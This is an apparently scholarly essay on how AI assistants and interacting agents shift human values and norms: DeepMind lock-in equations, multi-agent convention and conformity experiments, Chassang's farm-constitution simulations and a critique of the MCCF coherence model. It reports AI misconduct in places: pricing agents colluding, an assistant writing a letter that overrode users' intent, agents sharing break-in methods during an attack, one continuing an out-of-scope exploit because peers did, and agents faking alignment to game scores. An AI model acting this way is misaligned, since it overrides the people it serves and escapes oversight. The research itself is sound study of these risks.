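Tomašev and colleagues see value lock-in as the main risk of a fixed pull. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines lock-in as a state in which some ideas or values become dominant and persist while the alternatives become marginal or disappear. The basic DeepMind equations produce a weaker effect, because people's values fall behind but keep changing.

The effect grows if people's values also influence the environment, for example when hospitals change their rules to suit public opinion. If institutions follow average opinion as quickly as people learn, the environment changes more slowly than it would under outside forces alone. It changes at half that speed when α is 0, a third when α is 0.1, and a seventh when α is 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". Change continues even when α is 0.5.

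Qiu and colleagues describe a mechanism that can make an error permanent. Users tell an AI system what they believe, and it combines their beliefs and repeats the result to them. They treat the answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice and become more certain. Beliefs lock in when

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1.

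With 100 users, if both kinds of trust are even slightly above 0.1, where 1 means full trust, the group becomes confident in a false answer and further evidence doesn't correct it. The proof is about estimating an unknown quantity, so it fits a question about survival rates better than one about how much a month of life is worth.

The real-world evidence is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a year's record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models. In messages about morality, politics or religion, the variety of concepts fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, because something else may have changed on those dates. People may also type less varied messages to a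 chatbot without holding less varied values.

### How local values disappear

So far everyone has faced the same environment. Suppose instead that in one community patients want to hear a terminal diagnosis directly, and in another they want their families to hear it first. Call these ideals +1 and −1, and link one person from each community.

If neither ideal changes, each assistant eventually catches up with its user and its pull disappears. Only learning, *w*, and social pull, *s*, remain. The first person settles where the two balance:

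w(1 − V₁) = s(V₁ − V₂).

By symmetry V₂ = −V₁, so

V₁ = w / (w + 2s).

When social pull is as strong as learning, the two people settle at +1/3 and −1/3. When it is ten times as strong, they settle at about +0.05 and −0.05, and both communities have almost lost their distinct practice. Leibo and co-authors, who defend local norms, would count this as a loss.

As social pull grows without limit, everyone in a connected population approaches the same point. Mutual social pulls cancel out in the average, so this point is the average of everyone's ideals. Each person's error is then the distance from their own ideal to that average, and the mean squared error is the variance of the ideals. For two equal-sized groups with ideals at +1 and −1, the variance is 1.

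The squared error can be much larger for some people than for others. If 80% of people have the ideal +1 and 20% have −1, consensus is at 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. But the squared error is 0.16 for each person in the majority and 2.56, 16 times as much, for each person in the minority.

Tomašev and colleagues call this "normative mode collapse". The collapse would happen even without AI, since the assistants' pull has dropped out of the calculation. It depends on people staying linked to those they disagree with. In another simulation, people changed their links every ten steps to connect with the ten others whose values were closest to their own, and distinct clusters formed. Local values survived, but the communities had less to do with each other.

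### A constitution as a common target

A developer can have a similar effect by training every assistant on the same constitution. Tomašev and colleagues represent the constitution as a fixed point, C, that attracts each assistant's profile at a speed *k*. The profile then settles between the user's values and C, so the assistant keeps pulling its user towards C even when the world stands still. The strength of this pull is

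c = α × k/(λ + k).

With a neutral constitution at 0, the person whose ideal is +1 settles at

V₁ = w / (w + c + 2s).

Suppose the two communities have no contact, and k and λ are both 0.1. With α at 0.1, they settle at +0.5 and −0.5. With α at 0.5, they settle at about +0.17 and −0.17. The higher α makes the communities more alike even without contact between them.

A real constitution can require an assistant to respect different choices, so a single point can't represent it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest constitutions with different principles for different contexts. They also expect a constitution that favours judgment over rigid rules to work better, in principle, when circumstances change.

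Even so, one central instruction can push many answers in the same direction. Tsirtsis and colleagues had xAI's model Grok explain 78 posts about abortion, using the published instructions for the "Explain this post" feature on the social network X. Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points. When the researchers removed a guideline that asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives", the difference was no longer statistically significant. They did not test whether the explanations changed readers' minds.

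### A best set of values

Many pluralists would reject E because it gives every environment one best set of values. E can differ between groups, but within a group, anyone whose values differ from E counts as maladapted. A religious patient who wants every possible treatment would lose utility as her neighbours came to favour hospice, even if she had chosen carefully.

Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity, for example when human rights protections are being eroded. If public opinion drifted towards letting insurers end treatment to save money, an assistant that kept patients 120 steps behind the change might protect them. The equations show how quickly people follow a change, but someone has to judge separately whether they should.

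### Numbers without measurements

Nobody has measured α, λ or *w* in real people. Tomašev and colleagues chose the numbers, and a step could be a day or a year, so a distance of 0.24 is meaningful only relative to the other rows of the table. They present their equations as a low-effort way to find questions worth studying with more realistic simulations, and say that simulations cannot replace studies of real use. A developer could start such a study by randomly giving users assistants that update their profiles at different speeds, and tracking the users' stated values for a year.

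Existing evidence suggests that AI can shift people's views, but not always towards those they held in the past. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's long-held belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months.

There is better evidence that assistants can hold people to earlier positions. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, had six language models discuss a personnel decision with a simulated executive for ten rounds. The executive then asked for a document that contradicted the position reached in that discussion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 4 of 45 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in all 45. When five of the models received the same requests without the earlier conversation, they wrote every document. Because the models differ this much, a single α for everyone poorly describes a population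 that uses many of them.

Yang also ran an experiment in which 360 people chose to withdraw from an investment and asked an assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang scripted the assistant's replies, and in one version it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment. Of the participants who received this letter, 75% sent it, including 11 who still said they wanted to cancel. The experiment shows that an assistant can change what people do after they have changed their minds. Yang did not follow the participants long enough to show whether their values changed.

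### People who never argue

In these equations, people move towards the average of their neighbours' opinions, whether or not those neighbours have a good argument. They do not give reasons, make offers or form coalitions. Under an averaging rule, opinions would therefore converge somewhat whenever people see each other's views. In the Habermas Machine experiments, opinions did not converge without a mediator, although one short session may have been too little exposure.

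Averaging also cannot produce a rule like the one the hospice panel might reach, which requires the assistant to disclose the insurer's savings, because that rule does not lie between the two sides' starting positions. Researchers can add political processes such as voting to their models. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), for example, combines a series of Friedkin-Johnsen discussions with feedback from votes. In the DeepMind simulations, people can stop using an assistant, but they cannot vote, demand that it update its profile faster, or demand that its developer rewrite the constitution.

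## Whether norms survive among interacting AI agents

Suppose every health insurer in a country lets an AI agent set its premiums. Each agent follows its instructions, but each learns that if it cuts its price the others will too, so premiums stay high. An auditor who examined any one agent might find nothing wrong with it. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Fish and co-authors with a similar result. Pricing agents built on language models settled on their own on prices above the competitive level.

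Carichon and colleagues conclude that alignment is a dynamic and social process, because an agent's behaviour depends partly on which other agents it deals with and whether they cooperate or compete. They want researchers to consider jointly whether agents can complete a shared task, whether they respect basic human values, and whether each follows the preferences of the people it serves. In their example, agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company must deliver medical aid after an earthquake. All four want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants to distribute it by need, each government puts its own citizens first, and the company wants to keep costs down. The agents could cooperate smoothly and still fail to help the people who need it most.

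Carichon and colleagues take most of their other warnings from research on human groups, in which members defer to a confident leader or assume that somebody else is responsible. Their position paper reports no experiments. People defer to a boss partly because they fear for their jobs, and an AI agent has no job to lose, so researchers need to test whether agents behave the same way.

### Conventions among identical agents

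In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested groups of 24 copies of one language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five interactions, and the prompt did not mention a wider group. With three of the four models tested, everyone was using the same letter by about round 15. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

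The groups also favoured some letters over others, even when single agents did not. When agents based on Meta's Llama 3.1 could choose only Q or M, they picked M 50.8% of the time on their first move, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Yet all 40 groups settled on M because of how agents reacted to failure. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time.

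Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers must test alignment in groups as well as in single agents. Their data suggest that a developer could partly check for this bias more easily by giving a single agent different histories. But the developer would also have to know which histories come up often in a group, and that is hard to work out without running one. In the follow-up *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) report that the effect of group size is non-linear and differs between models, so a test with ten agents may be a poor guide to how a thousand would behave.

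The researchers then planted agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn a convention.

| Model | Agents needed to overturn M, the favoured letter | Agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None, because groups left Q by themselves |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

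Comparable experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%. The threshold varies so much between models that a security team could not rely on any single figure, and all four models are now old.

Barrie and Törnberg object that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. They also consider agreement trivial when agents repeat whatever worked last time. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that every model they asked described the game as one against a single partner, not a population. If each pair had stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. A planted minority also could not have overturned an outcome that the models were reciting from memory.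 This answers the charge of memorisation well, but it leaves open whether the results extend to more serious choices, such as whether to mislead a patient, where the developer may have trained the agent to have a strong preference that it lacks between Q and M.

### Following a majority

Models do have leanings on the questions in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, for which De Marzo and co-authors tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. One agent at a time saw what all the others in its group thought and then chose a side. The chance that it chose the first opinion closely fitted

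P = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where *m* is the first opinion's lead (the share of agents who hold it minus the share who hold the other), *h* is the model's own leaning, and β is the strength of its tendency to follow the majority. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

If β is 2 and *h* is 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group picks the first opinion 60% of the time. If 95% of the group hold the second opinion, the agent picks the first only 4% of the time, so the second opinion stays dominant even though every member leans slightly toward the first. Under the averaging rules of opinion dynamics, that small leaning would gradually move the group back toward the first opinion.

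Google's Gemma 3 behaved like this when choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of 50 that started evenly split came to favour the first, but groups that started with 90% favouring the second nearly always stayed with it. When the researchers added 35 stubborn agents to a group and later removed them, the group kept the stubborn agents' opinion. Even 225 stubborn agents made no lasting difference when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels. The formula implies that groups could get stuck on about 60% of the opinion pairs with Google's Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT.

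De Marzo and co-authors call a group "misaligned" when it holds the opposite of the position it would choose if it started evenly split. This differs from violating human values, and people disagree on how to classify gender. The agents had no memory and could not abstain or give reasons.

Some evidence of conformity comes from outside the laboratory. During the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents shared break-in methods on an improvised message board. Chassang quotes reasoning recorded during the attack. One agent noted that the exploit was outside its intended scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called what it saw on the board "clearly unethical" and refused. The first agent cited its peers as a reason to continue, though what an agent writes doesn't prove why it acted.

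### Leaders among identical agents

Auber (2026), in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, asked whether a hierarchy would appear among agents with equal positions and no common goal. Between 9 and 25 copies of a language model each drew on one square of a canvas that all of them could see. With no limits on how they described their work, they produced elaborate, separate pictures. Auber then allowed each agent only a few words to describe the canvas and told it to copy a neighbour if those weren't enough. Shared shapes appeared, and the agents copied some neighbours more than others.

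In the last version, the system also ranked the agents by how well they predicted how their drawing would affect the canvas, and showed everyone the ranking. Some agents led for a while, until a new shape spread from elsewhere and others took the lead. Auber infers that networks of individually well-aligned agents can still develop troubling inequalities.

The experiment gives this conclusion only weak support. Sessions lasted about an hour, and Auber did not control for an agent's place on the canvas or the wording of its prompt. The last version also let agents favor the best predictors, so much of the hierarchy came from the design itself. Auber acknowledges that the visible ranking may have amplified the effect, but points out that unequal copying began before the ranking existed. Repeating the experiment with hidden scores would help settle the question.

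### A norm that costs its followers something

Following a norm that protects people often puts an agent at a disadvantage, unlike agreeing on a letter. For example, an insurer's agent that tells patients how the insurer profits from their choices may lose business to an agent that doesn't. Chassang studies this problem with a game about farms.

Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops. Each farm is paired at random with a farm that grows the other crop, and if both agree to trade, they make beer. Each farm then decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Farms that invest more win more of the new farms, which inherit their constitution. A constitution that requires farms to give beer away therefore spreads more slowly.

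Chassang describes the spread with replicator dynamics, a standard model of natural selection in a very large population:

growth rate of a type = (its fitness − average fitness) / average fitness.

Fitness here means the beer a farm can expect to invest. Suppose altruists give away half their beer, selfish farms give nothing, and everybody trades. Altruists then have a fitness of 0.5 and selfish farms a fitness of 1. If 10% of farms are selfish, the average fitness is 0.55, so selfish farms increase by 82% per generation while altruists decline by 9%, and plain altruism disappears.

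The altruists could refuse to trade with farms that don't share. A lone selfish farm would then find no partner and die out. But a farm that shares and trades with anyone would do just as well as these enforcers, because nobody punishes leniency. Such farms could become common by chance, and selfish farms could then trade with them. The enforcers could add a rule against trading with lenient farms, but nobody would punish farms that ignored it. However many levels of rules they add, a farm can ignore the highest one without being punished. Chassang proves that no finite number of levels makes the population *evolutionarily stable*, meaning that it would return to its original state after any sufficiently small invasion by a new type.

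Recursive enforcers close this gap by refusing to trade with any farm whose rules are weaker than their own, and this refusal is itself one of the rules. A mutant farm that drops any part of the constitution can then trade only with other mutants. If mutants make up a share ε of the farms, a mutant has a fitness of at most ε, while an enforcer that gives away half its beer has a fitness of ½ × (1 − ε). Enforcers therefore do better whenever mutants make up less than a third of the population.

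Recursive enforcement can preserve a norm that everyone already follows, but it can't establish one, because an entirely selfish population is also stable. The first enforcers to appear in such a population would have nobody to trade with.

### One hundred farms run by a language model

Chassang tested these ideas by having OpenAI's gpt-6-luna make decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. All the farms in a run started with the same constitution, and each constitution had 10 runs. In every round, 40 farms closed and new ones replaced them. Each farm also had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of its ten slots for principles from scratch, using only the events of the last round. The model then revised every constitution as a whole, adding lessons such as which seeds grew well.

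| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Simple enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Recursive enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Both kinds of unconditional enforcement did better for humans than plain altruism. Recursive enforcers gave humans a larger share than simple enforcers did, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They did not give humans significantly more beer, because they refused so many trades that there was less to share. Chassang calls the share "alignment", but someone who depends on the beer would care more about the amount.

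The norm also faded under all three of these constitutions. In the last 20 rounds, farms gave humans only about 6%. Farms seldom deleted the sharing principle. More often they weakened it, attached conditions, or crowded it out with advice about seeds and growth. Refusals to trade, which were meant to protect generosity, continued after the generosity had faded. An insurer's assistant that kept rewriting its own instructions could similarly crowd out a rule about honest survival figures with tips for shorter conversations.

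Frequent rewriting accounts for part of the decline. Each principle had a 2.5% chance of being completely rewritten in each round, so even without competition, a line of farms had only about an 8% chance of keeping its original sharing rule for all 100 rounds. Chassang chose high rates of closure and rewriting to save computing costs, so the results are weak evidence of how quickly a real norm would fade. The comparison between constitutions is more informative because all of them faced the same rates.

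### Why recursive enforcement fails under repeated mutation

The stability proof assumes only one small invasion of a very large population. In a small population that keeps producing mutants, several can appear close together, and selfish farms then have an advantage. Suppose the population contains only recursive enforcers and selfish farms, so that each type trades only with its own kind. If enforcers give away half their beer, selfish farms grow faster once they make up more than a third of the population.

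With ten agents, one selfish mutant among enforcers has about a 2.6% chance of eventually taking over the whole population. One enforcer among selfish farms has a chance of about 0.005%, which is 512 times smaller. If mutations are very rare and equally likely in both directions, the long-run share of enforcers is

(1 − s)^(N−1) / [1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)],

where *s* is the share of beer given away and *N* is the number of agents. With half shared and ten agents, this is 1/513, or about 0.2%.

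However, the long-run outcome can take a very long time to arrive. By the same formulas, a lone selfish mutant among 50 agents would take over only about once in 400 million attempts. If mutants came one at a time, an enforcing population of that size might last longer than anyone would need it to. The simulated farms lacked this protection because the revisions changed many constitutions in every round.

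### Pragmatic enforcement

Chassang's remedy is an enforcer that applies its principles, which require sacrifice, only when enough others do too. In the theoretical version, when pragmatic enforcers have a large majority, they share with humans and exclude other types. In a minority, they behave exactly like selfish farms, so they are at no disadvantage. With the right thresholds and rare mutations, a population of pragmatic and selfish farms is entirely pragmatic at least half the time in the long run.

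In the experiment, a pragmatic farm gave humans 50% if its partner promised to share and 30% otherwise. It applied all its trading restrictions only if farms had given humans more than 40% on average in the previous round. Humans received about a quarter more beer under pragmatic enforcement than under simple or recursive enforcement, though the differences were at the edge of statistical significance. Sharing still declined over time but always stayed higher than under the other enforcement rules. Pragmatic enforcement also did best with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and in single runs with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini.

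These farms had more information than the others because their prompts included the average share and whether their partner had promised to share. Mentioning sharing in every round may itself have reminded the farms of the norm. A fairer comparison would give all the farms the same information.

The theoretical rule also has a drawback for humans, who receive nothing when pragmatic farms are in the minority. Pragmatic farms then have no advantage over selfish ones, so only luck can restore their majority. An insurer that followed this rule would fund night nurses as long as most of its competitors did. Chassang defends such conditions, arguing that a principle may last longer if its followers can survive hard times. That is reasonable for a firm that would otherwise go bankrupt, but every firm has an incentive to claim that times are hard.

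### Visible constitutions and silent humans

All the enforcement rules depend on farms seeing their partners' constitutions before they trade. At that point a farm has only promised to share, and it gives the beer afterwards. If a mutant could display the full recursive constitution and then keep all its beer, every enforcer would trade with it, and it would grow twice as fast as a farm that gave away half. The theory excludes such a mutant by assuming that a farm's type determines both what others see and what it does.

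Chassang recognises that outsiders cannot easily check, for example, whether Claude applies its published constitution to every important decision. Agents could instead judge one another by past conduct, but this would require reliable records and some way to stop a cheat from returning under a new name. Enforcement also works only while agents need each other, so a company that grew both barley and hops could ignore a boycott.

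Recursive enforcement would protect bad norms as well as good ones, because the proof depends on farms punishing any departure from the constitution, whatever its rules are. If people later decided that a rule was a mistake, the first farms to drop it would lose their trading partners.

The humans in this game could not make that decision anyway, because after the first round they cannot question a farm, change its constitution or ask for something other than beer. Auber suggests judging a network by whether its participants can freely join and leave, whether its designers follow the same rules as everyone else, and whether participants can recognise one another as peers, but the humans who drink the farms' beer are not participants.

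## Coherence fields compared with participatory proposals

In March 2026, Len Bullard, a retired software engineer, released a field model called the Multi-Channel Coherence Field (MCCF), in which he describes alignment as a participatory process among interacting agents. The MCCF is a hobby prototype on a personal blog. Bullard developed it with chatbots including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and nobody outside the project appears to have published a test of it. When he announced the code on a mailing list for 3D graphics, he wrote that the ideas still had to be tested. Brutzman (2026) forwarded the announcement to another list in *MCCF Philosophy Document (X3D with AI)*.

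In software engineering, *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (2026) similarly proposes that AI agents share summaries of their reasoning, so that alignment emerges from continual interaction rather than central control. Bullard's version puts the idea into simple arithmetic, which makes it easier to see what such a system would reward.

### Four channels and their weights

The MCCF scores the relationship between two agents on four channels, each from 0 to 1. *MCCF with vmPFC Analog* (2026), a long description of the system, lists signals that a live version could use to estimate these scores.

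| Channel | What it is meant to capture | Signal in a live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | Care and shared feeling | Pitch and energy of the voice |
| Behavioural | Consistency over time | Speed and deliberateness of speech |
| Predictive | Accuracy and honest uncertainty | Whether a remark fits what came before |
| Social | Attunement to the other agent | Smoothness of turn-taking |

Each agent has its own channel weights, which add up to 1. In the first version, *Multi-Channel Coherence Field (MCCF)*, an agent's coherence with another is the sum of the channel scores, each multiplied by the first agent's weight for that channel.

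Suppose the cancer patient and the insurer's assistant score 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 on the four channels, in the order of the table. The patient cares most about the emotional channel, so her weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and her coherence with the assistant is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.76.

The assistant's weights are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, which favour consistency and prediction. The same scores then give

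0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.69.

The system keeps both numbers. The version 2 announcement, *MCCF* (Bullard, 2026), treats a gap below 0.15 as normal and one above 0.40 as "pathological", so this relationship would pass.

*MCCF Philosophy & Manifesto* separates the social and predictive channels to expose flattery, but adding up the channels can hide it again. A flattering assistant that scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 1.0 on the four channels would get 0.78 under the patient's weights, slightly more than the more accurate assistant's 0.76. Under the other weights it would get only 0.63, so the choice of weights determines whether flattery is rewarded.

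The first version also adds a bonus for useful dissent, αD, where D measures how much a disagreement improved the outcome and α is the weight given to D. If D is 0.25 and α is 0.2, a coherence of 0.69 rises to 0.74. Later versions give the bonus only when the outcome improves, so agents gain nothing by starting pointless arguments. However, someone outside the system has to judge the outcome. If the insurer were the judge, a patient's objection might earn the bonus only when it saved money.

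### From coherence to action

The MCCF gives each possible action an "energy", and actions with lower energy are more likely. Despite this vocabulary, *MCCF Foundations & Scope* (2026) makes no claim about physical fields and describes coherence as a computed number. The March description in *Multi-Channel Coherence Field (MCCF) V.3 (Claude AI)* adds up three weighted energy terms without defining them. An April document, Bullard's *MCCF: A Unified Mathematical Theory* (2026), gives a definite formula for choosing what an agent will say:

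energy = (1 − coherence) + 0.8 × penalty for breaking a commitment − 0.2 × fit with the agent's character.

The chance of each reply is proportional to e^(−energy/T), where T, the "temperature", controls how random the choice is.

Suppose the assistant has promised to leave the decision about chemotherapy to the patient. It is choosing between a reply that keeps the promise and one that breaks it by recommending hospice, which carries a penalty of 0.5. With a weight of 0.8 on commitments, recommending hospice has 0.4 more energy if the replies are otherwise equal. At a temperature of 0.7, which is in the range Bullard calls typical, the assistant keeps its promise 64% of the time. At 0.1, it does so 98% of the time. Lowering the weight to 0.2 would reduce the figure at 0.7 to 54%.

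In *MCCF v1.1.0*, Bullard (2026) also lets the approval of trusted peers lower an action's energy. The default weight on approval is 0.25, and he warns that above 0.40 an agent could break its commitments in order to stay popular. In the example, full approval at the default weight would cancel 0.25 of the 0.4 penalty for breaking the promise. At a weight of 0.40, it would cancel the whole penalty.

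### Who participates in the MCCF

The project calls its first version participatory because each agent defines its own weighting. In practice, the project supplies characters with preset weights, such as the "Steward", which puts 0.40 on the emotional channel. An operator called the Gardener can change an agent's weights later, and another, the Librarian, records what happens.

The agents therefore participate only in that their weights enter the formula. No patient, nurse or other affected person chooses the four channels or the characters to include. By April, the project's stated aims were more modest. *MCCF (Multi-Channel Coherence Field)* (2026) presents it as a way to compare how different agents behave under the same conditions, and rejects any claim to prescribe ethical behaviour.

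### Tests and admitted weaknesses

In April, Bullard asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to find faults in the system. *Q Ships* (2026) reports that all three identified the same main gap, that an outsider could not reproduce the results without first writing a new evaluation. Grok also found that trust between two identical agents would settle at 2.5 on a scale meant to stop at 1. Bullard later added 21 automated tests, which use made-up data and no language model. The tests can check whether the code calculates what its author intended, but not whether the numbers measure anything about real relationships.

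In one trial, the Steward answered seven increasingly difficult questions and its coherence fell from 0.342 to 0.132. *Q Ships* leaves open whether this reflects the character's behaviour or faulty measurement. Some of the project's predictions are also nearly certain to come true. One is that small changes in an agent's weights will measurably change its behaviour, which is nearly certain because the weights are part of the formulas that produce the behaviour.

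Bullard acknowledges several weaknesses. Agents can game the system by pretending to be aligned. The software gives less credit to agents whose scores vary suspiciously little, but a deceptive agent could avoid this by adding random variation, while an honest agent with steady scores would lose credit. Signals can also drift until they lose their meaning. For example, if patients learned that a cheerful voice gets quicker answers, their tone would reveal less about how they felt.

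Groups can become echo chambers, in which everyone scores highly with everyone else. One remedy lets the Gardener insert an invented episode in which two agents disagreed and something good came of it. This may break the pattern in a simulation, but with real people it would falsify the record, as if the insurer added to a patient's file a productive argument she never had.

The energy weights have no approval process either. Bullard sets them by hand, and the software only requires that any change be logged with a reason. His documents leave open what legitimate process should set the weights and who should have standing to challenge them. He accepts that the central idea would fail if the results depended so heavily on the weights that no legitimate process could exist.

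### Two kinds of proposal

The MCCF is much cruder than the DeepMind model of personal assistants or Chassang's simulated farms, but all three differ from participatory proposals in similar ways.

| Question | Field models | Participatory proposals |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured? | Similarity, influence or behaviour across a population | Votes, ratings, reasons and acceptance of the result |
| Who sets the weights? | Usually the modeller, sometimes with estimates from data | The organisers or the participants |
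| How is disagreement treated? | As a distance, a rival type or a source of a bonus | As a claim to answer, accommodate or outvote |
| How is change handled? | The model updates agents repeatedly | Often through a single consultation, unless organisers repeat it |
| What counts as success? | Coherence, recovery from shocks or survival of a norm | A rule that people can accept, challenge and revise |

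The two approaches serve different purposes, so they are not direct rivals. A field model might predict how a rule on hospice would affect patients' views over ten years. That prediction would not establish whether the insurer had the right to impose the rule. A panel could give the insurer some of that authority, though its members could only guess at the rule's effect over that period.

### Coherence without consent

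A patient who has given up complaining may score higher than one who objects. Suppose the first patient scores 0.9 with the assistant on every channel, while the second scores 0.5 on every channel because she interrupts, raises her voice and disputes an answer. Since the channel weights add up to 1, their coherence scores are 0.9 and 0.5 whatever the weights are. A live MCCF measures social alignment partly by smooth turn-taking, so the first patient's silence could directly raise her score.

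Comparing the two sides' scores would catch some unequal relationships, but not those in which both sides have learned to behave smoothly. Group scores can also rise when someone who disagrees is removed. *MCCF Application* (2026), which compares news reports, defines the coherence of a whole set as the average over all pairs. Suppose an insurer applied this measure to ten people, nine of whom score 0.9 with each other and 0.1 with the tenth. Removing the tenth person would raise the average from 0.74 to 0.90 without resolving the disagreement.

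Comparisons between pairs can also miss a conflict among three or more groups. Suppose patients want night nurses, clinicians want scans and administrators want more phone staff. The insurer can afford any two of these but not all three, so comparing the groups in pairs reveals no conflict. *Global Coherence* (2026), which concerns the information that teams of AI agents hold, proves that pairwise checks guarantee overall consistency only in special structures. It also explains why a constraint that affects several agents needs an owner, which in this example means someone responsible for the whole budget.

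Other research also gives reasons not to treat coherence as success. *Quantum-like Architecture of the Social Atom* (2026), a speculative field model, uses "coherent state" to describe a population whose attention, interpretation and readiness to act have become aligned. This could include a panicking crowd. In *Alignment Backfire* (2026), language models working in Japanese complied with safety instructions by talking about group harmony without addressing any specific harm. A system that scored only the tone of their messages could wrongly count this as agreement.

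Bullard has come to treat very high similarity as a warning. *Measuring the Distance Between Character and Feeling* (Bullard, 2026) proposes using it to detect when a chatbot merely echoes a user's emotional state. His software raised an alarm at a similarity of 0.9967, when a second character entered a simulated garden. But the two characters had similar profiles from the start, so the alarm did not show that either had influenced the other.

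Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, separates four things that a coherence score can blur together: who controls a decision, whether the affected parties authorised it, what a model predicts and what happens. He points out that people may offer little resistance because they agree, because they cannot leave or because objecting is too burdensome. His measure of authorisation is the share of the total stake held by those who consent. Suppose patients have a stake of 5, the insurer 3 and clinicians 2. If only the patients refuse, the consenting share is 50%, regardless of the coherence among the three groups.

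Under Farzulla's strictest rule, everyone with a stake must consent. A lower threshold would allow majority decisions, though someone would still have to measure the stakes. He also notes that recording consent as yes or no does not distinguish enthusiasm from reluctant acceptance. A patient may approve a rule because she fears losing her health cover, so a vote can hide domination too. His paper also proposes an index of "friction" that combines stakes, alignment and missing information, but in his own simulations the index predicted losses less well than a model that treated their effects separately.

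### What a single consultation misses

A panel that votes once cannot see how its rule changes people. Suppose 40% of patients would choose hospice in January, and each year the assistant's advice persuades 5% of those who would not. The share reaches 43% after one year and 54% after five. The insurer could then claim majority support for a preference that its own assistant had helped create.

A second panel might record the new majority but could not show what caused it. Patients might have been persuaded by the assistant, by good experiences with hospice or by each other. A field model can represent each of these influences and suggest what to compare, such as patients who use the assistant and similar patients who do not. It can also show that an assistant is holding people back or that competition is gradually weakening a norm, which a single-day survey would miss.

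Small panels have trouble detecting gradual change, even if they meet every year. With results near 40%, two random panels of 100 people would differ by five points or more about half the time by chance alone, which is more than the three-point change in the first year. The insurer would therefore need a larger survey alongside its panel. It could use the same survey to check the model's predictions, which would at first depend on a guess about the assistant's influence.

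### Standing, reasons and a right to object

The equations begin with a list of agents, so the modeller has already decided who counts. A stranger whose operation the insurer might fund does not affect the result unless someone adds him to the list. Organisers of participatory processes also choose whom to invite, so participation does not automatically settle who counts, but it gives people who were left out a way to claim a place.

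People need standing because an AI system's values can limit what they can do. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) compares this to an abusive partner restricting someone's use of a bank account. Denying someone a use of an AI system could also be coercive, though the argument needs further development for ordinary users. It applies more readily to the patient if her insurer's assistant controls her access to care and she has no alternative.

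Field models also usually leave out people's reasons, which matters when they oppose the same rule for different reasons. One patient may oppose advice about hospice for religious reasons, and another because the insurer profits from it. Telling patients about the insurer's savings might satisfy the second patient but not the first. A modeller could add a dimension for each reason, but would first have to learn that the reason mattered.

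Someone must also be obliged to respond to objections. The MCCF project asks critics to prove its ideas wrong with code. It notes theoretical criticism but doesn't adopt it unless someone can demonstrate the fault. That may suit an experimental software project, but it would exclude a patient who can explain what is wrong with an answer but cannot program. Even if her disagreement earned a bonus in the equations, nobody would have to change the rule.

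In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), AI agents acting as critics can veto another agent's work. This gives dissent more power than a bonus does, because work the critics reject cannot proceed. The critics are still software with assigned roles, but the insurer could give a patients' panel the same power over the assistant's rules. A panel with a veto would rank well above one that the insurer only consulted on Arnstein's ladder of participation.

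### A test with repeated assemblies

A public insurer could run a three-year trial in several regions to test whether the two approaches work better together. In each region, an assembly of patients, relatives, clinicians and randomly chosen residents would set the assistant's rule on ending treatment and the weights in a simulated population, including how much each influence on patients' views matters. The insurer would then randomly assign each region to one of two versions.

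1. In half the regions, the first assembly's rule and weights would stay in place for three years.
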